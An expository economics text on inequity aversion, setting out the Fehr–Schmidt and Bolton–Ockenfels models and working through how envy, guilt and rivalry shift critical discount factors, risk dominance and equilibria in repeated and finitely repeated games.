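# Inequity aversion and envy in repeated games: how caring about relative payoffs changes equilibrium behaviour

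## Relative payoffs and repeated games: the basic concepts

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs, whether one is behind or ahead. Economists use it to explain why people give up money to change what somebody else gets. The textbook example is the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, suggests how to split 10 dollars. If the other player, the responder, accepts, both get what the proposer suggested. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers 2 dollars and keeps 8. A responder who cares only about money accepts, because 2 dollars is better than nothing, and a money-maximising proposer who foresees this offers as little as possible. Real responders often refuse. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of research, report such refusals from societies across the globe. Proposers often anticipate this, and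 they offer roughly 40% of the money on average.

Those two players meet once, but colleagues, neighbours and competing firms meet repeatedly, so a refusal today also affects what the partner does tomorrow. To work out how a dislike of inequality changes behaviour in that setting, we need a formula for the dislike and some vocabulary for repeated games.

### Envy and guilt as two numbers

The usual formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They separate a player's material payoff x, the money or points earned, from the utility U that the player tries to maximise. For player i facing player j,

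$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

When player j's payoff is higher than player i's, i loses α units of utility for every unit of the difference. When i's payoff is higher, i loses β units for every unit. The parameter α measures envy and β measures guilt. At most one of these losses applies at a time. A player who only maximises their own money has α = β = 0.

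A responder offered 2 dollars gets 2 − 6α from accepting and 0 from refusing, so she refuses if her α is above 1/3. More generally, accepting a share s below one half is worth s − α(1 − 2s), which is negative when s is below α/(1 + 2α). A responder with α = 0.75 therefore refuses anything under 30%. The threshold approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so even an extremely envious responder accepts an equal split.

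Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. Their main evidence is a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, whose subjects ranked outcomes much lower when another person earned more than they did, and showed a weaker aversion to earning more themselves. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. At β = 1, a player who is ahead would be as happy to burn a dollar as to keep it, which they think implausible. If she instead gives the dollar to her partner, the gap shrinks by two dollars and her utility changes by −1 + 2β, so she is indifferent at β = 0.5. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will pay one dollar if doing so destroys at least (1 + α)/α dollars of the other player's money, which is 1.25 dollars when α = 4.

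With n players, each one compares herself with every other player separately and averages the results:

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\Big[\alpha_i \sum_{j:\, x_j > x_i}(x_j - x_i) + \beta_i \sum_{j:\, x_j < x_i}(x_i - x_j)\Big]$$

The first sum runs over the players who earn more than i, and the second over those who earn less. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the weight of comparison from growing with group size. Inequality among the other players does not enter the function, which is why Fehr and Schmidt call this inequity aversion "self-centered".

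The formula contains only outcomes, but people also react to intentions. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Blount (1995) in which responders demanded more when the proposer had chosen the offer than when a random device had. In the data, a person who wants to punish a hostile intention will look like a person with a high α. Fehr and Schmidt accept that reading of their parameters, but it means that an α measured in one setting may not carry over to another. Partners in a repeated game also have a history of each other's intentions to react to.

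### The Bolton–Ockenfels alternative

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC* (the letters stand for equity, reciprocity and competition) start from the same premise, that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, but measure standing by the player's share of the total:

$$U_i = U_i(x_i, \sigma_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

Bolton and Ockenfels set the share σ to 1/n if the total is zero. Utility never falls when a player gets more money and their share stays the same. If the amount of money is fixed, utility is highest at a share of exactly 1/n and falls as the share moves away from that point in either direction. They don't specify the exact utility function, so their model has no single counterpart to α or β.

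With two players, the Fehr–Schmidt and Bolton–Ockenfels models mostly agree that a player who is behind wants the other to have less, and a player who is ahead will give something up so that the other has more. The models differ in larger groups. Suppose three players have payoffs of 4, 1 and 13. The player with 4 is below the average of 6, so in the Bolton–Ockenfels model her utility rises if the poorest player loses money, because her share of the total increases. In the Fehr–Schmidt model the same loss lowers her utility, because she is already ahead of that player. Fehr and Schmidt use this difference to argue for their model. In a group where everyone but one contributes to a common project, a contributor who cares only about her share of the total has no reason to punish the free-rider rather than another contributor.

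Models based on payoff shares also make odd predictions when payoffs change scale. In the handbook chapter *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, Fehr and Schmidt discuss Colin Camerer's example of an ultimatum game in which a refusal cuts both players' payoffs to 10% of the offer instead of to zero. Refusing leaves the shares unchanged and costs the responder money, so a Bolton–Ockenfels responder accepts every offer, however unequal. A Fehr–Schmidt responder refuses the same offers as in the standard game, because those offers give her negative utility and refusing reduces it to a tenth.

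Because the Fehr–Schmidt function is piecewise linear, it fits behaviour in the dictator game poorly. In that game, the recipient must accept the proposer's split. The function predicts that a dictator with β below 0.5 will give nothing and one with β above 0.5 will give exactly half, but many people give something in between. A curved function can account for these intermediate amounts, but it makes the algebra harder. For two-player repeated games, the linear version is usually good enough, and it has the advantage of representing envy and guilt with separate parameters.

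### Pure envy, rivalry and spite

If β = 0 and α is positive, the player is purely envious. She minds being behind and is indifferent to being ahead. A negative β gives rivalry, because the last term of the formula then adds to the player's utility for each unit of her lead. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) believed that such people exist but excluded them because a negative β changes almost nothing in the games they studied. For example, of the two parameters, only α affects how a responder reacts to a low offer. They checked this game by game and did not cover infinitely repeated games, so the exclusion needs to be re-examined for those.

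The literature uses these terms inconsistently. The handbook chapter lists Bolton's 1991 bargaining model under "envy". In that model, a player suffers from being behind and does not care once she is ahead, which is pure envy in the sense above, but with ratios instead of differences. Fehr and Charness use "competitive", "spiteful" and "envious" for players who put a negative value on the other's payoff both when behind and when ahead. Those players are rivals, which excludes anyone with β = 0. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, call a player "spiteful" if she puts the same negative weight on other people's money whoever is ahead. With two players, that is the special case β = −α. Their "competitive" players may have different weights when ahead and behind, and the definition includes pure envy as a boundary case.

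Sign conventions also differ. Fehr and Charness rewrite the two-player function as a weighted sum of the two payoffs, where the weight on the partner's payoff is −α when the player is behind and β when the player is ahead. An envy parameter of α = 0.5 therefore appears as a weight of −0.5 in their notation.

### A prisoner's dilemma with comparison

Most work on repeated play uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward. If both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With T = 10, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 0, mutual cooperation also yields the largest total, 12 points against 10 when one player exploits the other, so the pair cannot do better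 by taking turns exploiting each other.

The next example is a player with α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, both above the averages that Fehr and Charness report from experiments. When both players cooperate or both defect, their payoffs are equal, so her utility is her material payoff, 6 or 3 respectively. If she exploits a cooperator, she earns 10 and leads by 10, so her utility is 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. If she is exploited, she earns nothing and trails by 10, so her utility is 0 − 1.2 × 10 = −12. The table compares these utilities with those of three other players.

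| Outcome for the player | Points (own, partner's) | Money-maximiser (α = 0, β = 0) | Inequity-averse (α = 1.2, β = 0.5) | Purely envious (α = 1.2, β = 0) | Rivalrous (α = 1.2, β = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploits the partner | 10, 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Partner exploits her | 0, 10 | 0 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

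Comparing payoffs changes the value of an outcome only when the players' payoffs are unequal. Envy lowers the value of being exploited, while β lowers or raises the value of exploiting the other player, depending on its sign.

### Repeating the game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing only her own. For money-maximisers who play the prisoner's dilemma once, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, because defecting earns 10 instead of 6 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players would earn 6 instead of 3 if they both cooperated, but neither can bring this about by changing only her own strategy.

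Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In the ultimatum game, a money-maximising responder might announce that she will refuse anything under 5 dollars. If the proposer believes her and offers 5, neither gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the proposer offered 2 dollars, she would take it. Subgame perfection rules out such equilibria by requiring that the strategies form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that play never reaches if everyone follows those strategies. It predicts that the proposer will offer close to nothing and the responder will accept.

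In a repeated game, the same players play a single-round game, called the stage game, again and again. A strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history, and a player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from all rounds, with later rounds counting for less. The discount factor δ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one, so 6 points in every round for ever are worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + …, or 6/(1 − δ). Laboratory games cannot go on for ever, so experimenters use a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues, and the probability of continuing serves as δ. With δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average.

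The simplest strategy that can hold cooperation together is grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever. Suppose both players use it and both care only about money. Cooperating for ever is worth 6/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 10 once and 3 in every later round, which is worth 10 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice when

$$\delta \geq \frac{T - R}{T - P} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

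This is the critical discount factor. At δ = 0.5, defecting yields 13 points and cooperating yields 12, while at δ = 0.75, cooperating yields 24 and defecting yields 19. The threat is also credible, because once both players expect permanent defection, each does best to defect. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at any δ.

Even a player whose discount factor is above the critical value can't be sure which equilibrium her partner will play. Suppose she thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always. Grim trigger is then the better choice only if δ is at least (T + P − R − S)/(T − S), which is 0.7 here. This risk-dominance threshold is higher than the critical discount factor because it includes the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects.

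A money-maximiser who plays grim trigger punishes without resentment, because the threat of punishment keeps the partner in line. In *Why social preferences matter*, Fehr and Fischbacher distinguish retaliation in repeated dealings, which aims at future material benefit, from a taste for reciprocity, which leads people to retaliate even when they have nothing to gain. Rejecting an offer in a one-shot ultimatum game is therefore good evidence of a social preference. Defecting against a defector in a repeated game is much weaker evidence, since a selfish player would do it too.

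Grim trigger supports one pattern of play, but the folk theorem shows that many others are possible. If players are patient enough, any pattern that gives each of them a higher average payoff than she could secure on her own can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the running example, a player can secure 3 points a round by always defecting, so mutual cooperation, which gives each player 6, qualifies. So does a three-round cycle in which both players cooperate twice and then Ann defects while Bob cooperates. Ann averages about 7.3 points a round and Bob averages 4, which he accepts because he would get only 3 if cooperation broke down. The theorem allows a very large set of equilibria, many with unequal payoffs, and gives no way of choosing among them.

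A repeated-game model of players who compare payoffs must specify whether they compare them round by round or in total, because a formula for a single game does not determine this. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns exploiting each other over two rounds, so that each earns 10 in one round and 0 in the other, and ignore discounting. If they compare round by round, each has a utility of 5 in one round and −12 in the other, for a total of −7. If they compare totals, each has 10 points, so there is no gap and utility is 10. Two rounds of mutual defection give each player a utility of 6 under either rule. With the same α and β, turn-taking is therefore much worse than mutual defection under the first rule and clearly better under the second.

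## Theory of the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma

Round-by-round comparison keeps the theory simple. Each round's points turn into utilities, and the usual repeated-game calculations go through with the new numbers. (If players compared totals instead, a lead in one round could cancel a deficit in another, and nobody could work out the utilities one round at a time.) When mutual cooperation pays both players equally, comparison changes only two of the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. The temptation and the sucker's payoff become

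$$T' = T - \beta(T-S), \qquad S' = S - \alpha(T-S)$$

while R and P stay as they were. Guilt therefore works only through T′, the value of exploiting a cooperator, and envy only through S′, the value of being exploited.

### One round: from dilemma to coordination game

A player who expects her partner to cooperate gets R by cooperating and T′ by defecting. She does at least as well by cooperating when

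$$\beta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-S}$$

With T = 10, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 0, the cutoff for β is 4/10 = 0.4. A player with β above 0.4 wants to cooperate if she expects her partner to cooperate. If she expects her partner to defect, she defects too, however guilty she would feel about exploiting someone, because P is larger than S and envy only makes S′ worse.

When both players' guilt is above the cutoff, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which each player's best choice is to match the other's. Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012), in *Patience or Fairness?*, found that this game has three equilibria: both cooperate, both defect, or both randomise. If either player is below the cutoff, she will defect whatever her partner does. Her partner's best reply is to defect too, however guilty he feels, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

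The cutoff depends on both the payoffs and the person. In *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023) analyse the running example alongside a second game that differs only in paying each player 9 points instead of 6 for mutual cooperation. The cutoff in the second game is only 0.1, so someone with β = 0.2 faces a dilemma in the first game but a coordination game in the second.

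In the coordination game, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the single round and both players prefer it to mutual defection, but a small doubt about the partner can lead a player to defect. Take the player with α = 1.2 and β = 0.5. If her partner cooperates, cooperating gives her 6 instead of 5, a gain of 1. If her partner defects, cooperating gives her −12 instead of 3, a loss of 15. She should therefore cooperate only if she is at least 15/16, or about 94%, sure that her partner will.

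The doubt disappears if one player moves first and the other sees what she did. In Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013), *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences*, the second mover answers cooperation with cooperation if his β is above the cutoff. A first mover who knows this cooperates, because she earns 6 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. She would do so even if she cared only about money, so only the second mover needs enough guilt, whereas both players need it in the simultaneous game.

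### Guilt lowers the critical discount factor

Now suppose the players repeat the game for ever, with both using grim trigger. A money-maximiser keeps cooperating when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Comparison only replaces T with T′, so the condition becomes

$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R-\beta(T-S)}{T-P-\beta(T-S)}$$

In the running example this is (4 − 10β)/(7 − 10β). It is 0.57 for a player with no guilt (β = 0), 0.5 at β = 0.1, 0.4 at β = 0.2, 0.25 at β = 0.3 and zero at β = 0.4. For higher values of β the formula no longer applies and the value stays at zero, because cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round and needs no threat to sustain it.

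Guilt makes cooperation easier to sustain because it reduces the gain from betrayal without reducing the later loss. In every round after the betrayal, both players still get 3 points instead of 6. The threat of permanent defection also remains credible because neither player wants to cooperate with a defector. Permanent mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium for any α and any β that Fehr and Schmidt allow.

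The envy parameter α does not appear in the formula because a player deciding whether to defect is never behind her partner in either of the futures she compares. The two players are level in every round if she cooperates, and if she defects she is ahead for one round and level afterwards. Her partner is behind in that one round, but his envy cannot change the choice he has already made. When cooperation pays the players unequally, one of them is behind in every cooperative round, so α does enter the formula.

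*Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general starting point. It identifies which changes to the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma are certain to preserve cooperation in the infinitely repeated game if cooperation was sustainable before. The payoff from mutual defection must not rise, the payoff from mutual cooperation must not fall, and the payoff from betrayal must not grow too much relative to those two. The sucker's payoff can change freely as long as the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Inequity aversion does not change the first two payoffs and lowers the third, so it preserves cooperation. Envy changes only the sucker's payoff, so it does not affect whether cooperation is sustainable.

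Duffy and Muñoz-García describe the effect of guilt by saying that fairness works as a "substitute" for time discounting. In the running example the exchange rate is easy to work out. Players with discount factor δ can sustain cooperation if each has

$$\beta \geq \frac{4 - 7\delta}{10(1-\delta)}$$

A pair with δ = 0.5 needs a β of at least 0.1, and a pair with δ = 0.25 needs at least 0.3. Both players have to meet the condition, so the δ a pair needs depends on the player who feels less guilt. If a money-maximiser plays with somebody whose β is 0.5, the pair needs a δ of 0.57, the same as if both cared only about money.

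If experimental subjects cooperate at δ = 0.6 in this game, patience alone could explain it, since 0.6 is above the money-maximiser's threshold. But Duffy and Munoz-Garcia (2009), in the working-paper version of *Patience or Fairness?*, point out that a combination of discounting and social preferences may be sustaining such an equilibrium. Cooperation at δ = 0.5 would be more informative, because it can't be an equilibrium between money-maximisers. Even that wouldn't prove that the subjects feel guilt, since inexperienced subjects may cooperate only because they haven't worked out that defecting pays more.

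### Envy raises the risk of cooperating

The risk-dominance threshold applies to a player who thinks her partner equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always. Playing grim trigger gives her R/(1 − δ) against the first kind of partner and S′ + δP/(1 − δ) against the second. Always defecting gives her T′ + δP/(1 − δ) against the first and P/(1 − δ) against the second. With equal odds, grim trigger is the better choice when the first pair of numbers has the larger sum, which simplifies to

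$$\frac{R-P}{1-\delta} \geq T' - S' = (T-S)(1+\alpha-\beta)$$

The risk-dominance threshold is therefore

$$\delta \geq 1 - \frac{R-P}{(T-S)(1+\alpha-\beta)}$$

In the running example, the threshold is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70 for money-maximisers and 1 − 3/17, or about 0.82, for a player with α = 1.2 and β = 0.5. Bland and colleagues report the same two figures. They chose those values of α and β because these were the median estimates from an earlier experiment by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann. In Bland and colleagues' second game, where mutual cooperation pays 9, the threshold is 0.40 for money-maximisers and 0.65 for a player with the same α and β.

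So the same person has a critical discount factor of zero and a risk-dominance threshold well above the money-maximiser's. Because of her guilt, she would never want to leave a cooperative relationship, however short its expected life, but her envy gives her more to fear from trying to start one.

The formula also shows that this result is not specific to these numbers. The risk-dominance threshold depends on α and β only through the difference α − β. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so the threshold can never be lower than a money-maximiser's. Inequity aversion as they define it can make cooperation easier to sustain, never harder, and riskier to start, never safer. Cooperation can become both easier to sustain and safer to start only if players mind being ahead more than they mind being behind.

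The 50% in the definition is a convention, and it helps to calculate how confident a player must be that her partner will play grim trigger for cooperation to be worthwhile. Against grim trigger, cooperating gains her (R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T′ − P) relative to always defecting. Against a partner who always defects, it loses her P − S′. At δ = 0.75, the money-maximiser would gain 5 or lose 3 by cooperating, so she must believe the chance of grim trigger is at least 3/8. The player with α = 1.2 and β = 0.5 would gain 10 or lose 15, so she must believe it is at least 60%. The table gives the results for five kinds of player in the running example.

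| Player | α | β | Critical δ | Risk-dominance threshold | Confidence needed at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-maximiser | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 38% |
| Guilt without envy | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 23% |
| Inequity-averse | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 | 60% |
| Purely envious | 1.2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Rivalrous | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 100% |

The purely envious player shows the difference between the two thresholds most clearly. Her critical discount factor is the same as a money-maximiser's, but at δ = 0.75 she needs twice as much confidence before she will cooperate. All five players need less confidence as they become more patient. As δ approaches 1, the confidence needed falls towards zero, because the one-off loss from trusting the wrong partner becomes negligible next to the stream of gains from trusting the right one.

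Equilibrium theory alone does not determine which threshold should predict behaviour, because both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria above the critical discount factor. There is some reason to take the higher threshold seriously. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) found that experimental subjects predictably cooperate once the discount factor passes a particular level, which for money payoffs coincides with the risk-dominance threshold. Building on this result, Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, shows that passing this level also guarantees an equilibrium that survives small disturbances to the players' utilities and imperfect observation of their moves. In that equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise after anything else. If these results carry over from money to utility, envy should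 reduce cooperation in repeated games even though it does not affect the critical discount factor.

Envy also makes some punishments harder to use. Grim trigger never requires a player to fall behind on purpose, but more forgiving strategies often do. Suppose that after a defection, the defector must cooperate for one round while the partner defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If the defector refuses, she faces the same punishment in the next round. For players who maximise money, this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. For a player with α = 1.2, the round of punishment is worth −12. Refusing gives her 3 instead of −12 now, a gain of 15, but −12 instead of 6 in the next round, a loss of 18. She accepts the punishment only if 18δ is at least 15, which requires a δ of at least about 0.83. Envious players can therefore threaten permanent defection as easily as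 money-maximisers can, but they need more patience to sustain a punishment that ends with a return to cooperation.

### Players who do not know each other's preferences

All of this assumes that each player knows the other's α and β, which is a strong assumption for strangers in a laboratory. Duffy and Muñoz-García find that cooperation is sustainable for a larger set of parameter values when players know each other's social preferences than when they don't.

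The running example shows one way this happens. Let δ be 0.3, and let every player be either a money-maximiser or inequity-averse with α = 1.2 and β = 0.5. At this δ money-maximisers defect from the start. Two inequity-averse players who recognise each other can cooperate, because their critical discount factor is zero. If they can't recognise each other, starting with grim trigger gains each of them about 2.3 if she meets another inequity-averse player and loses her 15 if she meets a money-maximiser, so she will do it only if at least 87% of the population is inequity-averse. With β = 0.5 but no envy, 57% would be enough. So when preferences are private, envy affects whether cooperation can be an equilibrium, not just how risky it is.

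The 2009 version adds that incomplete information can help players select the efficient, cooperative outcome. The two results are compatible because uncertainty about the partner can shrink the range of games in which cooperation is possible and still favour cooperation over the other equilibria within that range.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies the one-shot game with private preferences, using altruism instead of inequity aversion. A player's utility is her own payoff plus a positive fraction of her partner's. Greed, T − R, is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and fear, P − S, is what she loses by cooperating with a defector. If fear exceeds greed, a player becomes more willing to cooperate the more she expects her partner to. A cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can then both exist under the same payoffs and the same correct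 beliefs about how altruistic people are in general, so two populations with identical preferences could behave in opposite ways.

In the running example, greed is 4 and fear is 3, so altruists don't satisfy that condition. Inequity-averse players satisfy it easily, because envy adds to fear and guilt subtracts from greed. If we apply the same comparison to T′ and S′, fear outweighs greed once α + β exceeds 0.1. Altruism and guilt can look alike when a player is ahead, but when a player is being exploited, an altruist takes some comfort in her partner's 10 points, while an envious player suffers from them. Expectations therefore matter much more for inequity-averse players.

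Hashidate also considers players who distrust their own estimate of the partner and give more weight to pessimistic possibilities. If her confidence is below a certain level, such a player defects even when her estimate is correct and supports cooperation.

### Rivalry raises the critical discount factor

The simplest model of a rivalrous player gives her the utility

$$V_i = x_i - \lambda x_j$$

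where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she wants her partner to do badly. For λ below 1, this is the Fehr–Schmidt function in another form. Dividing by 1 − λ, which doesn't affect her choices, gives a player with α = λ/(1 − λ) and β = −λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, for instance, α is 1 and β is −1.

Mutual cooperation is now worth (1 − λ)R to each player, mutual defection is worth (1 − λ)P, and exploiting a cooperator is worth T − λS. Substituting these into the ordinary formula for the critical discount factor gives

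$$\delta \geq \frac{T-\lambda S-(1-\lambda)R}{T-\lambda S-(1-\lambda)P} = \frac{4+6\lambda}{7+3\lambda}$$

in the running example. The threshold is 0.57 at λ = 0, 0.71 at λ = 0.25 and 0.82 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1 it reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough. The two players' utilities then always add up to zero, and whatever one gains the other loses. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth zero, since neither player is ahead, and there is nothing left to cooperate for.

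The sign of β determines whether the critical discount factor for Fehr–Schmidt players rises or falls. A positive β subtracts the same amount from its numerator and denominator, which moves it towards zero, while a negative β adds the same amount to both, which moves it towards 1. A purely envious player has a β of zero, so her critical discount factor stays at 0.57. She hates being behind but doesn't care about being ahead, so she is no harder to hold to a cooperative agreement than a money-maximiser. A player with a negative β enjoys being ahead and is harder to hold, because defecting gives her a lead as well as points.

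The negative values of β that Fehr and Schmidt left out make a great difference in the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Duffy and Muñoz-García also exclude these "status seekers", which they note simplifies the analysis. Their conclusion that social preferences can substitute for patience therefore applies to people who dislike being ahead. Rivals, who like being ahead, need more patience than money-maximisers to sustain cooperation.

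Political scientists have debated the same issue under the name of relative gains. If states care about being stronger than other states, not just about being well off, cooperation between them may be very difficult. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that relative gains impede cooperation when there are only two actors. He finds that they matter much less if the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and even less when there are more than two competitors.

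Rivalry hinders cooperation most when there are only two players. Suppose Ann is a complete rival, with λ = 1, who compares her payoff with the average of everybody else's. If Bob is the only other player, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises both payoffs by 3 and leaves Ann's utility unchanged. If there is also a third player, Carol, whose payoff doesn't change, the average of the others' payoffs rises by only 1.5. Ann's utility therefore rises by 1.5, because she and Bob have both gained relative to Carol. With many players like Carol, Ann's gain gets close to the full 3 points.

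### What the folk theorem allows

By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible pair of payoffs that gives both of them more than their minmax. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) uses the standard definitions of feasible and minmax payoffs. The feasible payoffs are the stage game's payoff pairs and all their weighted averages. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold her to when she responds as well as she can, so it measures the worst possible punishment.

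With round-by-round comparison, the theorem applies unchanged to the transformed game's utilities. The worst punishment is usually the same too. The partner defects, the player defects in return, and both get 3. Since their payoffs are equal, neither envy nor guilt reduces their utility. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the stage game, which allows a simpler version of the theorem. In the version stated in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023), patient players can use credible threats to reach any feasible payoff pair that is better for both than a stage-game equilibrium.

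Players who feel strong guilt are an exception. When β is above 0.7, exploiting a cooperator is worth less than 3, so a partner can hurt such a player more by sometimes cooperating than by always defecting. With α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, exploitation is worth only 2. A partner who cooperates at random about 79% of the time holds this player to roughly 2.2 whatever she does, because she feels guilty if she defects and risks being exploited if she cooperates.

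The set of payoff pairs that players will accept changes much more. A money-maximising Bob accepts a three-round cycle in which he and Ann cooperate twice and then she exploits him. If both players have α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, Bob's average utility from the cycle is (6 + 6 − 12)/3 = 0. He would rather defect forever and get 3, so he no longer accepts the cycle.

More generally, suppose Ann exploits Bob in a fraction f of the rounds and they cooperate in the rest. Bob's average utility is 6 − (6 + 10α)f, which is at least 3 as long as

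$$f \leq \frac{3}{6+10\alpha}$$

A money-maximising Bob tolerates exploitation in up to half the rounds, and at that limit Ann averages 8 points and Bob 3. With envy at α = 1.2, he tolerates it in at most one round in six, so the most unequal averages possible are about 6.7 for Ann and 5 for Bob. Envy does not help Bob sustain equal cooperation, but it limits how much Ann can extract from him. If he is a rival of the λ type, he tolerates less exploitation as λ grows, and none at λ = 1.

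If Ann cares only about money, she prefers the three-round cycle to steady cooperation. If she also feels guilt, with β = 0.5, the cycle gives her a utility of 17/3, or about 5.7, which is less than the 6 she gets from steady cooperation. When both players have β above 0.4, permanent mutual cooperation is the best feasible outcome for each of them, so they no longer disagree about which equilibrium to aim for.

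The theorem also rules out some arrangements that treat the players equally. If Ann and Bob take turns exploiting each other, each averages 5 points, and patient money-maximisers can sustain this. If players compare payoffs round by round, each one's average utility is 5 − 5(α + β), which falls below the 3 from mutual defection once α + β is above 0.4, so a fairly mild dislike of inequality is enough to prevent turn-taking. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium for any α and β, so even players who both want to cooperate can end up there.

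## Games with a known last round

Grim trigger deters defection because there is always another round in which to punish it. If the players know which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round. When two money-maximisers play the running example for ten rounds, each earns more in round ten by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect. In round nine both know they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing later and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the first round onward. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

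If a stage game has only one Nash equilibrium, repeating it a known number of times produces a game with only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players play the stage-game equilibrium in every round. Economists routinely use this result, above all in the theory of industrial competition, and experimenters invoke it when the same subjects play a fixed number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the result does not require subgame perfection, since every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game leads to defection in every round. But the result depends heavily on common knowledge of the number of rounds. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible when this common knowledge fails even very slightly.

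If players compare payoffs round by round, the result also holds for those who dislike inequality, but it applies to utilities instead of points. If either player in the running example has a β below 0.4, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so both defect throughout. If both have a β above 0.4, a single round is a coordination game with several equilibria, so the result no longer applies and the two can cooperate in all ten rounds.

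### How past rounds change the last one

Backward induction breaks down at its first step when players compare their total payoffs. Oechssler (2011), in *Finitely repeated games with social preferences*, points out that backward induction treats the last round as a fresh game, which is correct only if earlier rounds don't affect what the players want in the last one. A player who compares totals enters the last round ahead, behind or level, and her best choice may depend on which. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a repeated game, because each round starts from a different position.

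His simplest example is a dictator who chooses between three allocations: 0 for herself and 100 for the recipient, 40 each, or 100 for herself and 0 for the recipient. Suppose she likes the equal split best. With the Fehr–Schmidt function, this requires a β above 0.6, because keeping everything is worth 100 − 100β and the equal split is worth 40. If she makes the choice twice with the same recipient, two equal splits give each of them 80. If she instead keeps 100 in one round and gives away 100 in the other, each ends up with 100. She prefers that, so repeating the equal split is not an equilibrium of the two-round game.

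In his second example, an investor and a trustee play five rounds. If the investor doesn't invest in a round, she gets 2 and the trustee gets 0. If she invests, the trustee either splits the proceeds, 4 each, or keeps all 8. When the investor's β is above 0.2 and the trustee's is below 0.5, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of a single round is no investment, because the trustee would keep everything. But if four rounds pass without investment, the investor has 8 and the trustee has nothing. If she then invests in the last round and he keeps all 8, they finish with 8 each, which she prefers to finishing with 10 against his 0. The investor therefore invests in one of the rounds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the five-round game.

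The third example is an ultimatum game over 100, played twice. The proposer cares only about money, and the responder refuses anything below 30 in a single round. Oechssler assumes that she is indifferent between the total payoffs (0, 0), (70, 30) and (150, 50), where the proposer's total comes first. The proposer can then offer 30 in the first round and only 20 in the second, and she accepts both. If he offered 30 in both rounds, he would earn 10 less.

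This last example depends on the model of inequity aversion. The assumed indifference fits the Bolton–Ockenfels model, in which a responder whose share stays at 30% gains from receiving more money, and the proposer can take that gain away by offering her less. It doesn't fit the Fehr–Schmidt model. There, a responder who refuses offers below 30 has α = 0.75, so totals of 70 and 30 are worth 30 − 0.75 × 40 = 0 to her, and totals of 150 and 50 are worth −25. She therefore refuses 20 in the second round and holds out for 30 again. The old result still holds here because she is behind throughout, and the Fehr–Schmidt function is linear as long as the same player stays behind.

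Oechssler states the general condition as a form of linearity:

$$U_i\Big(\sum_t x_i^t,\; \sum_t x_j^t\Big) = \sum_t U_i\big(x_i^t,\, x_j^t\big)$$

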